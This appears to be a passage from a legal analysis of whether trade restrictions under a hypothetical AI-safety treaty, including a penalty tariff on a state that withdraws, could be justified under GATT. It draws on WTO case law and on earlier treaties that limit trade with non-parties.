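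*AB in Tyres and the Chapeau Jurisprudence* (2007), a commentary published soon after the ruling, notes that this was the first time the Appellate Body had said that a measure's objective matters under the chapeau. In the shrimp case, the Appellate Body had rejected an American argument that a good policy goal could justify discrimination. The two rulings are compatible if they are read to mean that a good aim does not excuse every difference in treatment, but that a difference unrelated to that aim is very hard to excuse.

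This is probably the most damaging precedent for an AI agreement. The participating states may argue that their treaty required them to penalise L, but Brazil had both a treaty obligation and a judgment against it, and still lost. The Appellate Body observed that Brazil could have defended the ban on health grounds before the Mercosur tribunal, so the two sets of rules did not necessarily conflict. States drafting an AI agreement have even more freedom to avoid a conflict, because they can leave out any obligation that is inconsistent with GATT.

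The European Union had a more sympathetic reason for its exception in the seal case. It banned products from commercial seal hunts because Europeans objected to the animals' suffering but, to protect the livelihoods and traditions of Inuit and other indigenous communities, allowed products from their hunts. The exception's criteria concerned who hunted, why, and how they used the seals, not the animals' welfare. The first-instance panel found that only Greenland benefited in practice.

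The Appellate Body accepted in 2014 that the EU's ban on seal products was necessary to protect public morals but found that it failed the chapeau. Seals can suffer just as much in the indigenous hunts that the ban exempted, and the EU had not explained why it could do nothing more for them without harming the communities. *Sealing the Deal*, a note published by the American Society of International Law, points out that the EU had not sought to improve animal welfare in these hunts. The criteria for the exemption were also vague. The EU could not say whether hunters had to use part of each seal themselves or only part of a whole season's catch, so products from hunts that were really commercial might qualify.

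The seal ruling is slightly more flexible than the tyre ruling. Under it, an exemption's link to the measure's aim is one of the most important factors but not the only test, so a panel might accept an exemption made for some other good reason. The government would need to draft the exemption narrowly and limit how far it undermines that aim.

### Four states with the same safeguards

Suppose four states admit the same inspectors, monitor their chips the same way and train nothing above the limit. The first participates in the agreement, the second never joined, the third is Country L in version 1, and the fourth also never joined but is an ally of several participating states. A general tariff on L would probably fail the necessity test in version 1, but assume that all the measures pass it.

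| State | Treatment | Reason for the treatment | Problem under the chapeau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating state | No restriction | The AI agreement binds it | None, if other states can qualify by equivalent means |
| State that never joined | Product import ban | It is outside the agreement | Its goods are as safe as those of a participating state |
| Country L, version 1 | Product import ban and 25-point tariff | It left the agreement | It poses no greater danger than the state that never joined |
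| Ally outside the agreement | No restriction | Its political friendship | Friendship does not make its AI safer |

The state that never joined resembles the uncertified countries in the shrimp case whose trawlers used turtle excluder devices. The participating states could argue that their safeguards are more durable, but they would have to let the outsider show that its safeguards are just as durable.

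Exempting the ally creates a problem even though its AI is safe. If the ally's safeguards are good enough to admit its goods, the same safeguards should be enough to admit goods from L and the state that never joined. L would use the exemption to show that the participating states could protect their people without a ban. They could solve this problem by exempting every state that met the same standard, but then exemptions would no longer depend on the alliance.

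The extra tariff on L is the hardest to defend. Neither L nor the state that never joined has any duty under the agreement, and both behave the same way. If anything, the participating states know more about L, because they have years of inspection records. The only difference they have named is that L once belonged to the agreement, which does not by itself make its AI dangerous.

### The argument from broken reliance

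The best reply is that the participating states relied on L's membership. While L was a party, they sold it chips on the terms for parties. They may also have shared safety research with it and held back their own training runs because they believed L was doing the same. They did not rely in this way on states that never joined.

Some of this reliance affects the danger. Suppose L bought 200,000 AI chips as a party, while the state that never joined could buy only 10,000. If both dropped their safeguards tomorrow, L could train a much larger system much sooner. Scher and colleagues fear this pattern. A panel might accept L's larger stock of chips as a relevant difference in conditions.

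However, the chips would justify only measures that deal with the chips. The participating states could ask L for closer monitoring than they ask of a state with 10,000 chips, or refuse to sell L more chips until it agreed. A 25-point duty on L's textiles would not make the chips safer, and it would apply equally to a departing state that had bought no chips.

L could add that it left lawfully and that the notice period gave the others a year to change their plans. The others may be disappointed, but the test under the chapeau is whether the difference in treatment is connected with the aim of protecting life, not whether it is fair between former treaty partners. Brazil's Mercosur partners had a legal right to sell their tyres, and even that did not justify favouring them.

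The participating states might also argue that a state that has left one agreement is more likely to abandon its safeguards later. The strength of this argument depends on why the state left. They would have much more reason to worry if L's government said it wanted larger training runs than if L left over its share of the inspection budget. The state that never joined may have stayed out because it wanted the freedom to train whatever it liked, in which case it would be the greater risk.

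Finally, they could argue that the heavier penalty protects life by deterring other departures. This connects the penalty to the aim better than any argument Brazil could offer. But they would need evidence that L's exit threatened the agreement more than another state's refusal to join. The tariff would also have to end when L proved its safeguards, because a tariff that ended only when L rejoined would be as rigid as the original shrimp rules. The heavier penalty might also discourage states from joining, since they would face higher tariffs if they joined and later left than if they never joined.

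### A measure that could satisfy the chapeau

The participating states would have a much better case if they based the restriction on conduct. They might refuse safety-critical products, such as control systems for power stations, that contain AI from a company that trains above the limit or refuses inspection. The rule would apply to companies in every country, including their own. It would not affect L in version 1, but in version 2, where L trains above the limit, it would affect L and any other state whose companies did the same.

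The participating states would also have to accept equivalent safeguards. L might prefer inspectors from a neutral country to those of the AI agreement, or use monitoring equipment in its chips in place of frequent visits. Under the 2001 shrimp ruling, they could insist on equally good protection but should let L show that another method provides it. Equivalence is harder to show for AI than for shrimp nets, because researchers can count the turtles a net catches but have no agreed measure of how well a data centre is controlled. The participating states should therefore publish what an equivalent system must be able to do, such as detect any training run above the limit within a week of its start.

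Negotiation could take too long if L had already begun a dangerous training run. The American talks over turtles lasted years. To prepare, the participating states could offer a standard inspection arrangement to every state outside the agreement from the beginning, and to L during its notice period. L's part in negotiating the original agreement would help them show that they had not simply imposed their own standard. They would still have to continue the talks after the restriction began.

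In March, the participating states could tell L that they have evidence of a training run above the limit and give it 60 days to respond. In May, they would publish a decision with reasons and restrict the products. L could appeal to a review board independent of the officials who made the decision. The board would also check every six months whether the restriction is still justified, and lift it once inspectors confirm that L has restored equivalent safeguards, even if L has not rejoined the agreement.

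This design would remove the penalty for the act of leaving. L would lose some trade if it behaved dangerously after leaving, but no more than a state that had never joined and behaved the same way.

### The EU carbon border dispute

Governments have long argued about whether a country may charge imports based on the exporting country's policies. In the early 1950s Belgium charged a levy on foreign goods bought by its public bodies unless the exporting country had a similar system of family benefits. It exempted several countries but not Norway or Denmark, which complained. In 1952 a GATT panel found that the levy broke GATT's rules and was hard to reconcile with its spirit, though Belgium did not rely on Article XX. Vidigal and Donoghue show that two GATT panels in the 1990s took a similar view of American rules on tuna, before the Appellate Body rejected that approach in the shrimp case.

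The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has reopened the argument. Under a 2023 regulation, importers of certain goods, such as steel and cement, must pay for the emissions from making them, but can deduct a carbon price already paid in the country of origin. If the EU's carbon price is €80 a tonne and making a tonne of steel causes two tonnes of emissions, the importer owes €160, ignoring transitional discounts. If the manufacturer has already paid €60 at home for those emissions, the importer owes €100. The amount therefore depends on both the factory's emissions and its government's climate policy.

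On 25 September 2026 the WTO agreed to Russia's request for a panel on the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (Ziegler 2026, *Panel to review EU carbon border adjustment mechanism and emissions trading scheme*). The panel will also examine an alleged export subsidy in the EU's emissions trading scheme.

If the EU relies on Article XX, the panel may have to decide how far an importing member must recognise different policies with the same aim. A country might cut emissions through regulation instead of a carbon price, and its exporters would then have no payment to deduct. A state that controls AI without joining the AI agreement raises a similar problem. The panel might also consider the exemption for Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland, which take part in the EU's emissions trading system or have linked their own to it. That exemption depends on an arrangement with the EU,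 but it is more closely connected to the measure's aim than Brazil's exemption was, because factories in those countries face a similar carbon price.

Vidigal and Donoghue note that the chapeau restricts discrimination between countries in the same conditions, but that it is unclear whether it also requires a member to make allowances for countries in different conditions. They also ask whether trade law should limit coercion, since a country with a large market could otherwise impose almost any standard on foreign producers as long as it treated them all alike. Both points would matter to a poorer state that could not afford the inspections an AI agreement required.

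A ruling for the EU would help the participating states defend restrictions that vary with how a company trains its AI. It would do little to help them defend the general tariff on L, because under the carbon charge a clean steelmaker pays less than a dirty one in the same country, whereas the tariff would add the same 25 percentage points to the duty on every L exporter's goods.

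## Existing treaties that restrict trade with non-parties

Governments have restricted trade with outsiders for more than thirty years, and the participating states could point to this if Country L complained that they had no right to penalise outsiders. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds all limit what their members may trade with non-members. These four are the best models for an AI agreement's trade rules, but none restricts trade as broadly as the general tariff.

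### What the four regimes restrict

| Regime | Goods covered | Who counts as an outsider | Start of the restriction | Is compliance without membership enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Mainly ozone-depleting chemicals, and listed products containing them | A state that has not accepted the controls on that chemical | 1990 for imports and 1993 for exports, later for newer chemicals | Yes, if the parties confirm it |
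| Basel Convention | Hazardous waste, household waste and much plastic waste | A non-party | 1992 | Only under a separate agreement |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Listed toxic chemicals and their ingredients | A non-party | 1997 for the most dangerous group, 2000 for the next | No, but a third group may be sold with a certificate |
| Kimberley Process | Rough diamonds | A non-participant, or a participant that falls below minimum standards | 2003 | No |

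The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its trade rules, set out in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, ban imports of these chemicals from non-parties and exports to them. Parties must also ban imports from non-parties of listed products that contain some of the chemicals, unless they objected to the list in time. They must discourage exports to non-parties of equipment for making the chemicals and may not offer new subsidies for these exports, but they do not have to ban such exports.

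Amendments to the Montreal Protocol have added more chemicals, and a state can be a non-party for some chemicals but not others. The trade bans can start long after governments agree to them. Governments agreed in 2016 to control HFCs, which warm the climate, but the ban on trading them with non-parties begins only in 2033.

The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the OPCW, which implements it, sorts chemicals into three schedules. Parties may send Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, only to other parties. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that textile makers also use in dyeing. For the convention's first three years, until April 2000, parties could sell Schedule 2 chemicals to a non-party if its government certified how the buyer would use them. Since then, the convention has banned all sales of these chemicals to non-parties. Schedule 3 includes phosgene,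 which manufacturers use to make plastics. Parties may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties, but the buyer's government must certify that the use is permitted, name the users and promise not to pass the chemicals on.

Schedule 3 is less strict largely because its chemicals have bigger civilian markets. Rautenbach and Kumar explain in *Chemical Weapons Convention* that industry may produce these chemicals in large commercial quantities, unlike those in Schedule 2.

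The Basel Convention forbids parties to export hazardous or household waste to a non-party or import it from one. When parties trade waste with each other, the exporting country must notify the other governments in writing. Since 2021 the convention has also covered much plastic waste. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* proposes that negotiators of a future plastics treaty consider a much broader ban, covering all imports of plastic materials, products and waste from non-parties.

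Governments created the Kimberley Process because rebels in Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were paying for wars with rough diamonds. *The Kimberley Process* (Price, 2003) links such diamonds to conflicts that killed more than two million people. Participating governments certify each shipment and refuse to trade rough diamonds with non-participants. The scheme is not a treaty. *The Waiver Power of the WTO* (Feichtner, 2008) notes that the scheme's rules describe what participants "should" do, so each government has to make them binding through its own laws.

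### Complying without joining

Of the four, only the Montreal Protocol has a general exemption for non-parties that follow its rules. Parties may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to show this. The non-party must also apply Article 4's trade bans to other non-parties.

An AI agreement with the same clause could let L keep buying chips in version 1, where it maintains every safeguard, provided that L refused to sell chips to non-compliant states. L would not qualify in version 2, where it trains AI above the limit. The clause would help the participating states satisfy the chapeau, because the revised American shrimp rules were upheld partly because they accepted equivalent protection. But under the Montreal clause, parties "may" permit the trade, and the outsider has no vote at the meeting. If the participating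 states used the same wording and then refused L for political reasons, the clause would add little to their defence before a WTO panel.

Under Article 11 of the Basel Convention, a party may trade waste with a non-party if they have a separate agreement that protects the environment as well as the convention does. The United States, which signed the convention in 1990 but has never ratified it, trades waste with Canada and Mexico under such agreements. L could propose a similar arrangement for chips, with inspections as strict as those of the AI agreement.

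The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such route for Schedule 2 chemicals. Egypt is not a party, so suppliers in states that are parties cannot sell thiodiglycol to an Egyptian textile mill, even if the mill would use it only for dyeing. The parties could defend this rule on the ground that inspectors have no right to visit the mill. That defence would not apply to L in version 1, because L still admits inspectors.

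The Kimberley Process does not accept a non-participant's own proof that its diamonds are conflict-free, so it would exclude even a peaceful country with a reliable certificate of its own. Feichtner thinks this could be unjustifiable discrimination under the chapeau.

### What happens to a state that withdraws

After an initial period of membership, a state can leave the Montreal Protocol or the Basel Convention on one year's notice. It can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on ninety days' notice. The trade restrictions on non-parties, and the exemptions from them, apply equally to former parties and states that never joined. No state appears to have withdrawn from any of the three treaties, so these rules remain untested on a departing state.

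The Kimberley Process can also shut out a state that has not chosen to leave. A committee checks whether participants still meet the minimum requirements, and the other participants can treat a state that fails as a non-participant. The Central African Republic lost its right to export diamonds in 2013, during a civil war, because of conditions in its diamond trade. In 2024 the Kimberley Process announced that it had fully lifted the ban.

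The participating states could cite these regimes to justify treating L like a state that never joined, but not to justify a special penalty for leaving, such as an additional 25-point tariff.

### Why only the diamond ban received a waiver

The Kimberley participants asked the WTO for a waiver, which suspends a trade obligation. The United States was especially worried. In February 2002 the investigative arm of Congress had warned that a ban on trade with non-participants might violate GATT's Article XI. Price listed more than thirty WTO members that produced or traded rough diamonds but had not joined, including Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and any of them could have brought a WTO complaint.

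Congress then provided that its diamond law would take effect only when the president certified that a WTO waiver was in force or that the UN Security Council had adopted a suitable binding decision. The president made the certification in July 2003, in a letter published as the White House's *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003).

Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone requested the waiver in November 2002, and the WTO granted it in May 2003, with effect from January. It suspended Articles I, XI and XIII for bans on rough diamond trade with non-participants. It did not cover the ban on trade in uncertified diamonds between participants, which WTO members considered lawful anyway. Members extended the waiver three times, most recently to the end of 2024, according to CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*. Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024)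 shows that a further extension was on the WTO's agenda that December. The European Union still relies on the waiver in its entry in the WTO's database of trade restrictions (*European Union #229 (v.4)*, 2024).

The waiver gives L little support for arguing that such bans are otherwise illegal. The decision states that members granted the waiver for legal certainty and that it does not prejudge whether the bans were consistent with WTO law. The European Communities and Switzerland thought they did not need the waiver, although both asked to be covered.

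The other three regimes probably managed without a waiver because their goods are dangerous in themselves. CFCs destroy ozone wherever anyone releases them, hazardous waste can poison people near a dump, and scheduled chemicals can become weapons. Bans on these goods fit fairly easily under Article XX or XXI. Feichtner observes that the danger of rough diamonds comes from who sells them and how the sellers spend the money, rather than from the stones themselves.

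Price argued that the diamond ban fell within GATT's exceptions anyway, because it was multilateral, endorsed by the UN, and necessary to protect human life and security. Feichtner was less sure that the exceptions covered the ban on trade with non-participants, because its main purpose was to persuade more countries to join, and wide membership of an international scheme is not among the aims listed in Article XX. The same objection applies to a penalty meant to keep states in the AI agreement.

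Timing may have mattered too. When governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, a defendant could still veto a GATT panel. A lawyer from the GATT secretariat also advised the negotiators that Article XX might cover their trade bans. By 2002, WTO rulings were binding, and the United States had lost the case over its first shrimp ban.

### What the lack of litigation shows

No WTO panel has ruled on the restrictions that any of these regimes places on non-parties, nor did any GATT panel before 1995. The lack of rulings could mean that WTO members accept such restrictions, or that none has had enough reason to bring a case.

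There is some evidence that WTO members accept these restrictions. Nearly all of them belong to the three treaties, and they could hardly call the trade clauses illegal while applying them. Governments also report the restrictions openly. Hong Kong, one of the outsiders on Price's list, later notified its own ban on rough diamonds from non-participants (WTO, *Hong Kong, China #5126 (v.1)*). In *A Conversation with World Trade Organization* (2025), an interview by the ACSS, an association of sanctions specialists, WTO staff explain that export and import bans may be permitted as exceptions to Article XI and that members have to notify them. They do not suggest that a treaty makes a ban lawful by itself.

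A better explanation for the lack of cases is that outsiders have had little reason to sue. Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, so the only outsiders left are states that have not accepted some of its amendments. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties. Egypt and Israel are WTO members outside it, but neither is likely to start a public dispute over access to ingredients for chemical weapons. The United States can trade waste through separate agreements, and the waiver removed most of the grounds for a case about diamonds. For most outsiders, joining, finding an exemption or giving up a little trade was easier than bringing a case.

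The silence is therefore weak evidence that members agree on what GATT means, because a government may stay silent when too little trade is at stake to justify a dispute. The participating states could still argue that decades of open practice show that bans on dangerous goods are not inherently abusive. But L would have far more reason to sue than any of these outsiders. If L sold the participating states $100 billion of goods a year and all those goods faced an extra duty of 25 percentage points, a WTO case would cost very little by comparison.

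### The debate in the Committee on Trade and Environment

WTO members have discussed treaty-based trade restrictions in their Committee on Trade and Environment since 1995. Early on, the European Communities wanted to change or clarify Article XX so that it plainly covered measures taken under environmental treaties. Some other governments preferred case-by-case waivers. Many developing countries thought the existing exceptions were enough and feared that looser rules would invite protectionism. In its 1996 report, the committee did not recommend changing the rules, but it accepted that trade measures might be needed in some cases, particularly where trade was directly related to the source of an environmental problem.

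In 2001 ministers meeting in Doha agreed to negotiate on how WTO rules relate to trade obligations in environmental treaties, but only on how the rules apply between parties to the same treaty. Under the mandate, which Feichtner quotes, the talks were not to "prejudice the WTO rights of any Member that is not a party".

This left out the most difficult cases, which involve non-parties. If two parties to the Montreal Protocol argue about a shipment of CFCs, both have accepted its trade rules, whereas a non-party loses trade under rules it never accepted. The negotiations never produced an agreement, even on the easier question of disputes between parties.

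L would be an outsider to the agreement, and ministers left the rights of outsiders out of the Doha negotiating mandate. L could cite the mandate as a sign that members did not expect a treaty to reduce an outsider's trade rights. The participating states could answer that the mandate only preserved whatever rights outsiders already had, including the limits in Articles XX and XXI. That answer is probably right, but they would still have to prove that an exception applies. The mandate also concerned environmental treaties, so an agreement under it might not have covered AI.

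### Comparison with the three measures against L

**The chip export ban** has the most support in existing treaties. The Montreal Protocol bans exports of the chemicals it controls to non-parties, and the Chemical Weapons Convention does the same for weapon ingredients that also have peaceful uses. AI chips are similar to those ingredients because they are harmless on their own but necessary for making something dangerous.

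The comparison also shows that the ban may be too strict. AI chips have a large civilian market, like the chemicals in Schedule 3, which parties may sell to outsiders with a certificate. The participating states could answer that a certificate from L's government would be worth little without inspections, but in version 1 inspectors could check it. The restriction on chipmaking equipment goes further than the Montreal Protocol, which only discourages exports of the equivalent technology. The Basel Convention is a weaker model because its export rules mainly protect the receiving country from waste, whereas the chip ban would deny L something it wants.

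**The product import ban** has a partial model in the Montreal Protocol's list of products that contain controlled chemicals. A refrigerator from a non-party could leak CFCs in the importing country, much as a car from L could carry dangerous software. Parties can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they may not be able to tell where the AI in a car was trained.

The Montreal negotiators also considered goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. Parties had to decide whether banning such goods was feasible, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat lists a 1993 decision on the subject. They never introduced the ban. Trager and colleagues' proposal could face a similar problem, because it would cover goods with AI anywhere in their supply chains. If L's AI helped to design a shirt, customs officers would find no trace of the AI in the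 shirt, just as they would find no CFCs in the circuit board.

**The general tariff** has no precedent in any of the four regimes. A country outside the Montreal Protocol could not sell CFCs to a party, but the Protocol did not raise duties on its unrelated goods. The Kimberley Process comes closest to the argument for the tariff, because it tries to cut off money that pays for harm. But its participants stop buying only rough diamonds from a non-participant, and can still buy its other goods, including polished diamonds.

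## Consent, countermeasures, Security Council decisions and waivers

The general tariff on Country L is unlikely to be justified under Article XX, and justifying it under Article XXI(b) depends on there being a crisis between states. The participating states could also argue that L broke the AI agreement before it left, that L accepted the tariff in advance, that the UN Security Council ordered it, or that the other WTO members allowed it.

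| Ground | What the participating states would need | Could it cover version 1, where L keeps every safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | A breach of the AI agreement while L was still a party | No |
| Advance consent | A clear promise from L when it joined | Perhaps, if a panel applied the promise |
| Article XXI(c) | A Security Council decision that obliges states to act | In theory, but the Council would be unlikely to act |
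| Waiver | The votes of 125 WTO members, and in practice no objection from any | Yes, until it expires |
| Authoritative interpretation | The same | Only if GATT's wording could bear the meaning |

### Countermeasures for a breach before L left

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law permits in response to another state's earlier wrong. For example, if one state illegally seizes another's merchant ship, the injured state may suspend a treaty obligation to the first state until it returns the ship.

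In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility. The injured state must call on the other state to comply, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. Its purpose is to make the other state stop the wrong and repair the damage, so the injured state must lift it once that has happened.

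Neither L's lawful departure nor its later training run in version 2 was wrongful, so the participating states would need to rely on a breach L committed while it was a party. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention would preserve their claim. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, Article 70 releases a departing state from future performance but leaves intact the rights and obligations that arose before the withdrawal took effect. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Security Council likewise affirmed that a state remains responsible for NPT breaches it committed before withdrawing.

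Suppose L's withdrawal takes effect on 1 January, and in March an engineer reveals that L had secretly begun a training run above the limit the previous October. Every participating state could probably claim to be injured. The Commission gives disarmament treaties as an example of treaties whose breach injures all the other parties, because each party disarms on the understanding that the others will. A limit on AI training works in much the same way.

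Even then, a countermeasure would be a poor penalty for leaving. The participating states could demand that L delete the secretly trained model, and stop selling it chips until it did. Once L had deleted the model and repaired any other damage, they would have to resume sales, whether or not L rejoined. A tariff on all of L's goods would be harder to defend as proportionate than the chip ban. A third country whose machines contained L's AI could still complain about the product import ban, because a countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the state that committed the wrong.

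The participating states might argue instead that L never validly left. Finke notes that parties have disagreed about whether another state's withdrawal was legitimate, as with North Korea's from the NPT. L followed the procedure in the worked case, but if it had given two months' notice rather than twelve, its obligations might have continued, and a training run above the limit would then have breached them.

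They also could not suspend GATT on the ground that L's departure had changed the circumstances. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which Finke discusses as a possible way out of an AI agreement, applies only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent. L's participation in an AI agreement could not have been a basis for consent to GATT, because WTO members accepted GATT decades before anyone proposed such an agreement.

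### Whether WTO law admits countermeasures

If L did commit an earlier breach, it is unsettled whether a WTO member may suspend GATT obligations in response to the breach of another treaty. A member clearly may not suspend them unilaterally in response to a breach of WTO rules. Article 23 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding forbids a member to decide for itself that another has broken those rules and then retaliate. It must first bring a case and obtain authorisation.

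Opponents of countermeasures would extend that ban to other treaties. If any treaty breach could justify a tariff, governments could return to unilateral trade retaliation by citing a fishing or aviation agreement instead of GATT. The limits in Articles XX and XXI would also matter much less. Michael Hahn argued in 1991 that Article XXI had replaced the general right to take countermeasures through trade. In 1982 GATT's members had undertaken not to restrict trade for non-economic reasons in ways inconsistent with GATT.

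Opponents also doubt that a panel could rule on the defence, because it would have to decide whether L had broken the AI agreement, and panels exist to settle disputes about WTO agreements. The Appellate Body gave a similar reason when it rejected Mexico's defence of its soft drinks tax.

Supporters of trade countermeasures rely on the text of Article 23, which concerns violations "under the covered agreements", meaning the WTO agreements. The negotiators expressly restricted retaliation for WTO breaches and wrote nothing about other breaches. Countermeasures are part of general international law, and supporters think a treaty should not remove them without saying so. Losing them would matter considerably, because many states do not accept the jurisdiction of an international court, and trade is one of the few peaceful means of pressure available.

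They add that Article XXI protects a member's security, whereas a countermeasure pressures another state to obey the law. The illegal seizure of one merchant ship wrongs the victim but may not threaten anyone's essential security. If WTO law left no room for a response, governments might stretch the security exception, which does not require proportionality, to cover such cases.

Past practice does not strongly support either side. In 1974 Germany restricted landings of Icelandic fish during a dispute over fishing waters. It defended the restriction as a countermeasure and argued that an act lawful under general international law could not be illegal under GATT. Iceland replied that GATT could deal only with GATT matters, and no other government took a position. Saudi Arabia and its allies relied on countermeasures before the ICJ when Qatar challenged the closure of their airspace, but Saudi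 Arabia did not use that defence in the WTO piracy case.

The ICJ's 2020 decision in the airspace dispute weakens the objection about jurisdiction. The Court held that the UN aviation agency's council could hear Qatar's complaint even though the defence raised matters outside aviation. By analogy, a WTO panel could examine the AI agreement, but only as far as needed to decide a GATT claim.

Supporters of the defence have the better argument on the wording of Article 23, but a panel would probably still be reluctant to accept the defence, given the Appellate Body's reasoning in Mexico's case. The participating states could make it easier for the panel to accept by having a neutral tribunal under the AI agreement rule on the breach first. The panel could then consider that ruling and would not need to investigate L's training run itself.

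### Accepting a tariff before joining

The participating states would not need to prove any breach if L had agreed to the tariff when it joined. Under Article 20 of the Commission's articles, an act is not wrongful towards a state that validly consented to it, provided the act stays within the limits of that consent.

Article 41 of the Vienna Convention also lets some parties to a multilateral treaty change it between themselves if the treaty provides for such changes. They can also make a change that the treaty does not prohibit, if it does not affect the other parties' rights or obligations and is compatible with the treaty's purpose. One could argue that a tariff on L's goods meets these conditions. L's competitors in other countries might even gain from it.

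A 2015 ruling on Peruvian farm duties is an obstacle to that argument. Peru charged an additional duty on certain agricultural imports under a system that compared world prices with a floor price. In a free trade agreement signed in December 2011, Guatemala accepted that Peru "may maintain" this system and that the agreement would prevail over conflicting WTO rules. Guatemala nevertheless challenged the duties at the WTO in 2013 (*Waiving WTO Rights in an FTA?*, 2014). Peru had still not ratified the agreement, so it was not in force.

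The WTO Appellate Body has held that a member can give up its right to bring a dispute, but must do so clearly, and that nobody should assume lightly that it has. The Appellate Body therefore rejected Peru's argument that Guatemala had given up its right to challenge Peru's import duties and was acting in bad faith. Guatemala had accepted the duties in their trade agreement without promising not to challenge them, and the agreement let each side choose the WTO as the forum for a dispute.

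Peru also argued that Guatemala's consent changed what the WTO rules meant between the two countries. The Appellate Body replied that interpretation cannot turn the words "shall not maintain" into "may maintain". An interpreter looks for the common intention of all the parties to a treaty, and under Peru's approach the same WTO rule could mean something different for each pair of members. The International Law Commission's articles on consent and waiver did not help Peru either, because they do not explain what counts as a forbidden farm duty.

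In *Peru--Agricultural Products* (2015), the Appellate Body held that the WTO's specific provisions on amendments, waivers and free trade agreements prevail over the general rule in Article 41 of the Vienna Convention. This is the most damaging part of the ruling for the participating states. According to a commentary on the ruling, it bars two members from changing their WTO obligations between themselves except by the routes that WTO law provides. The commentary also notes that the ruling seems to reject an argument made by Joost Pauwelyn and others.

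The ruling leaves some room for disagreement, because the Appellate Body found it unclear whether the trade agreement allowed Peru to keep duties that broke WTO rules. It discussed Article 41 only on the assumption that the agreement did. *FTA Law in WTO Dispute Settlement* argues that panels should recognise clear changes to WTO commitments in a free trade agreement if the agreement itself meets GATT's conditions. This proposal would not help an AI agreement much, since an AI agreement is not a free trade agreement. A penalty tariff would be an odd term even in a free trade agreement, because the Appellate Body stressed that GATT allows such agreements in order to facilitate trade and bring economies closer together. It also doubted that they could serve as a general excuse for reducing members' WTO rights.

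### How a survival clause might be worded

A survival clause, which Article 70 of the Vienna Convention permits, keeps part of a treaty in force for a state that has left. Italy's withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty took effect in 2016, but the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after that date, so the British oil company Rockhopper could still bring an arbitration against Italy in 2017.

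A clause in the AI agreement might read:

> For five years after a party's withdrawal takes effect, each remaining party may impose an additional duty of up to 25 percentage points on goods originating in the withdrawing party, even if the duty would be inconsistent with GATT 1994. Each party consents to these duties and agrees not to challenge them in WTO dispute settlement. This article continues to bind a party after it withdraws.

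The wording addresses the ambiguities in Guatemala's case by stating that the duty may be inconsistent with GATT and by including both consent to the duty and a promise not to sue. The consent covers only duties up to the maximum rate and within the five-year period. It would not cover a duty of 30 points or an export ban.

A panel might still not apply the clause, however clearly it is drafted, because the Appellate Body has said that members must change their WTO obligations through WTO procedures. The promise not to sue is more likely to hold, because the Appellate Body accepted that a member can give up its right to bring a case. But it looked for such a promise in a "mutually acceptable solution" to a dispute, which must itself be consistent with WTO law, and left open whether another form might be enough. L made its promise before any dispute existed and in return for a tariff that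 violates GATT.

L might also argue that it accepted the clause only because it needed chips. That argument would probably fail. The Vienna Convention voids a treaty that a state obtained through the threat or use of force, but economic pressure alone is generally not enough.

If the panel ignored the clause, the participating states could try to enforce it elsewhere. The AI agreement could let its own tribunal award compensation if L broke its promise not to sue. L could then owe compensation for bringing a case it had won at the WTO, though the tribunal might hesitate to penalise L for using a right that a WTO panel had just upheld.

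Advance consent has a firmer basis when the WTO's own treaties record it. For 12 years after China joined in 2001, its accession protocol let other members restrict surges of Chinese imports under easier conditions than usual. China had agreed to this less favourable treatment, and panels could apply the terms because the protocol was part of WTO law. A state now seeking membership could in theory accept a similar clause about leaving an AI agreement. The WTO (2026) reported in November that Ethiopia was still negotiating its entry, and it described Uzbekistan's talks as having entered a critical phase (WTO, 2026). But the states most likely to build frontier AI are already members, so it is too late to make such a clause a condition of their entry.

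The participating states could instead attach the consent to particular goods. Resolution 1887 encouraged suppliers of nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand the equipment back if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement. A chip supplier could write the same condition into its contracts. This would cover chips L bought while it was a party, though L might refuse to return them. If governments required the condition only for some countries, they would also have to defend it under GATT.

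A deposit would avoid trade law almost entirely because, unlike a tariff, it would not affect the treatment of L's goods. Each state might pay $500 million into a fund when it joined and lose the money if it left. A large enough deposit might deter withdrawal, but it could also deter poorer states from joining.

### Security Council decisions under Article XXI(c)

Article XXI(c) permits a member to act "in pursuance of its obligations under the United Nations Charter" to maintain international peace and security. If the Security Council ordered all states to stop selling AI chips to L, the participating states could comply without proving that an emergency exists or that the chips are going to a military buyer.

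The word "obligations" matters because Article 25 of the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but they may ignore its recommendations. The Council's resolutions on Southern Rhodesia show the difference. In November 1965 it called on states to do their utmost to break off economic relations with the territory's white-minority government. In December 1966 it decided that UN members must prevent imports of listed Rhodesian goods, including tobacco and chrome. The second resolution created an obligation to stop that trade, but the first is much harder to read as creating one.

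The wording is not always so clear. In a 1971 opinion on Namibia, the ICJ advised looking at a resolution's terms, the debate that led to it and the Charter articles the Council relied on. To order economic sanctions, the Council normally finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. General Assembly resolutions calling for trade sanctions do not create the same duty, however many states vote for them.

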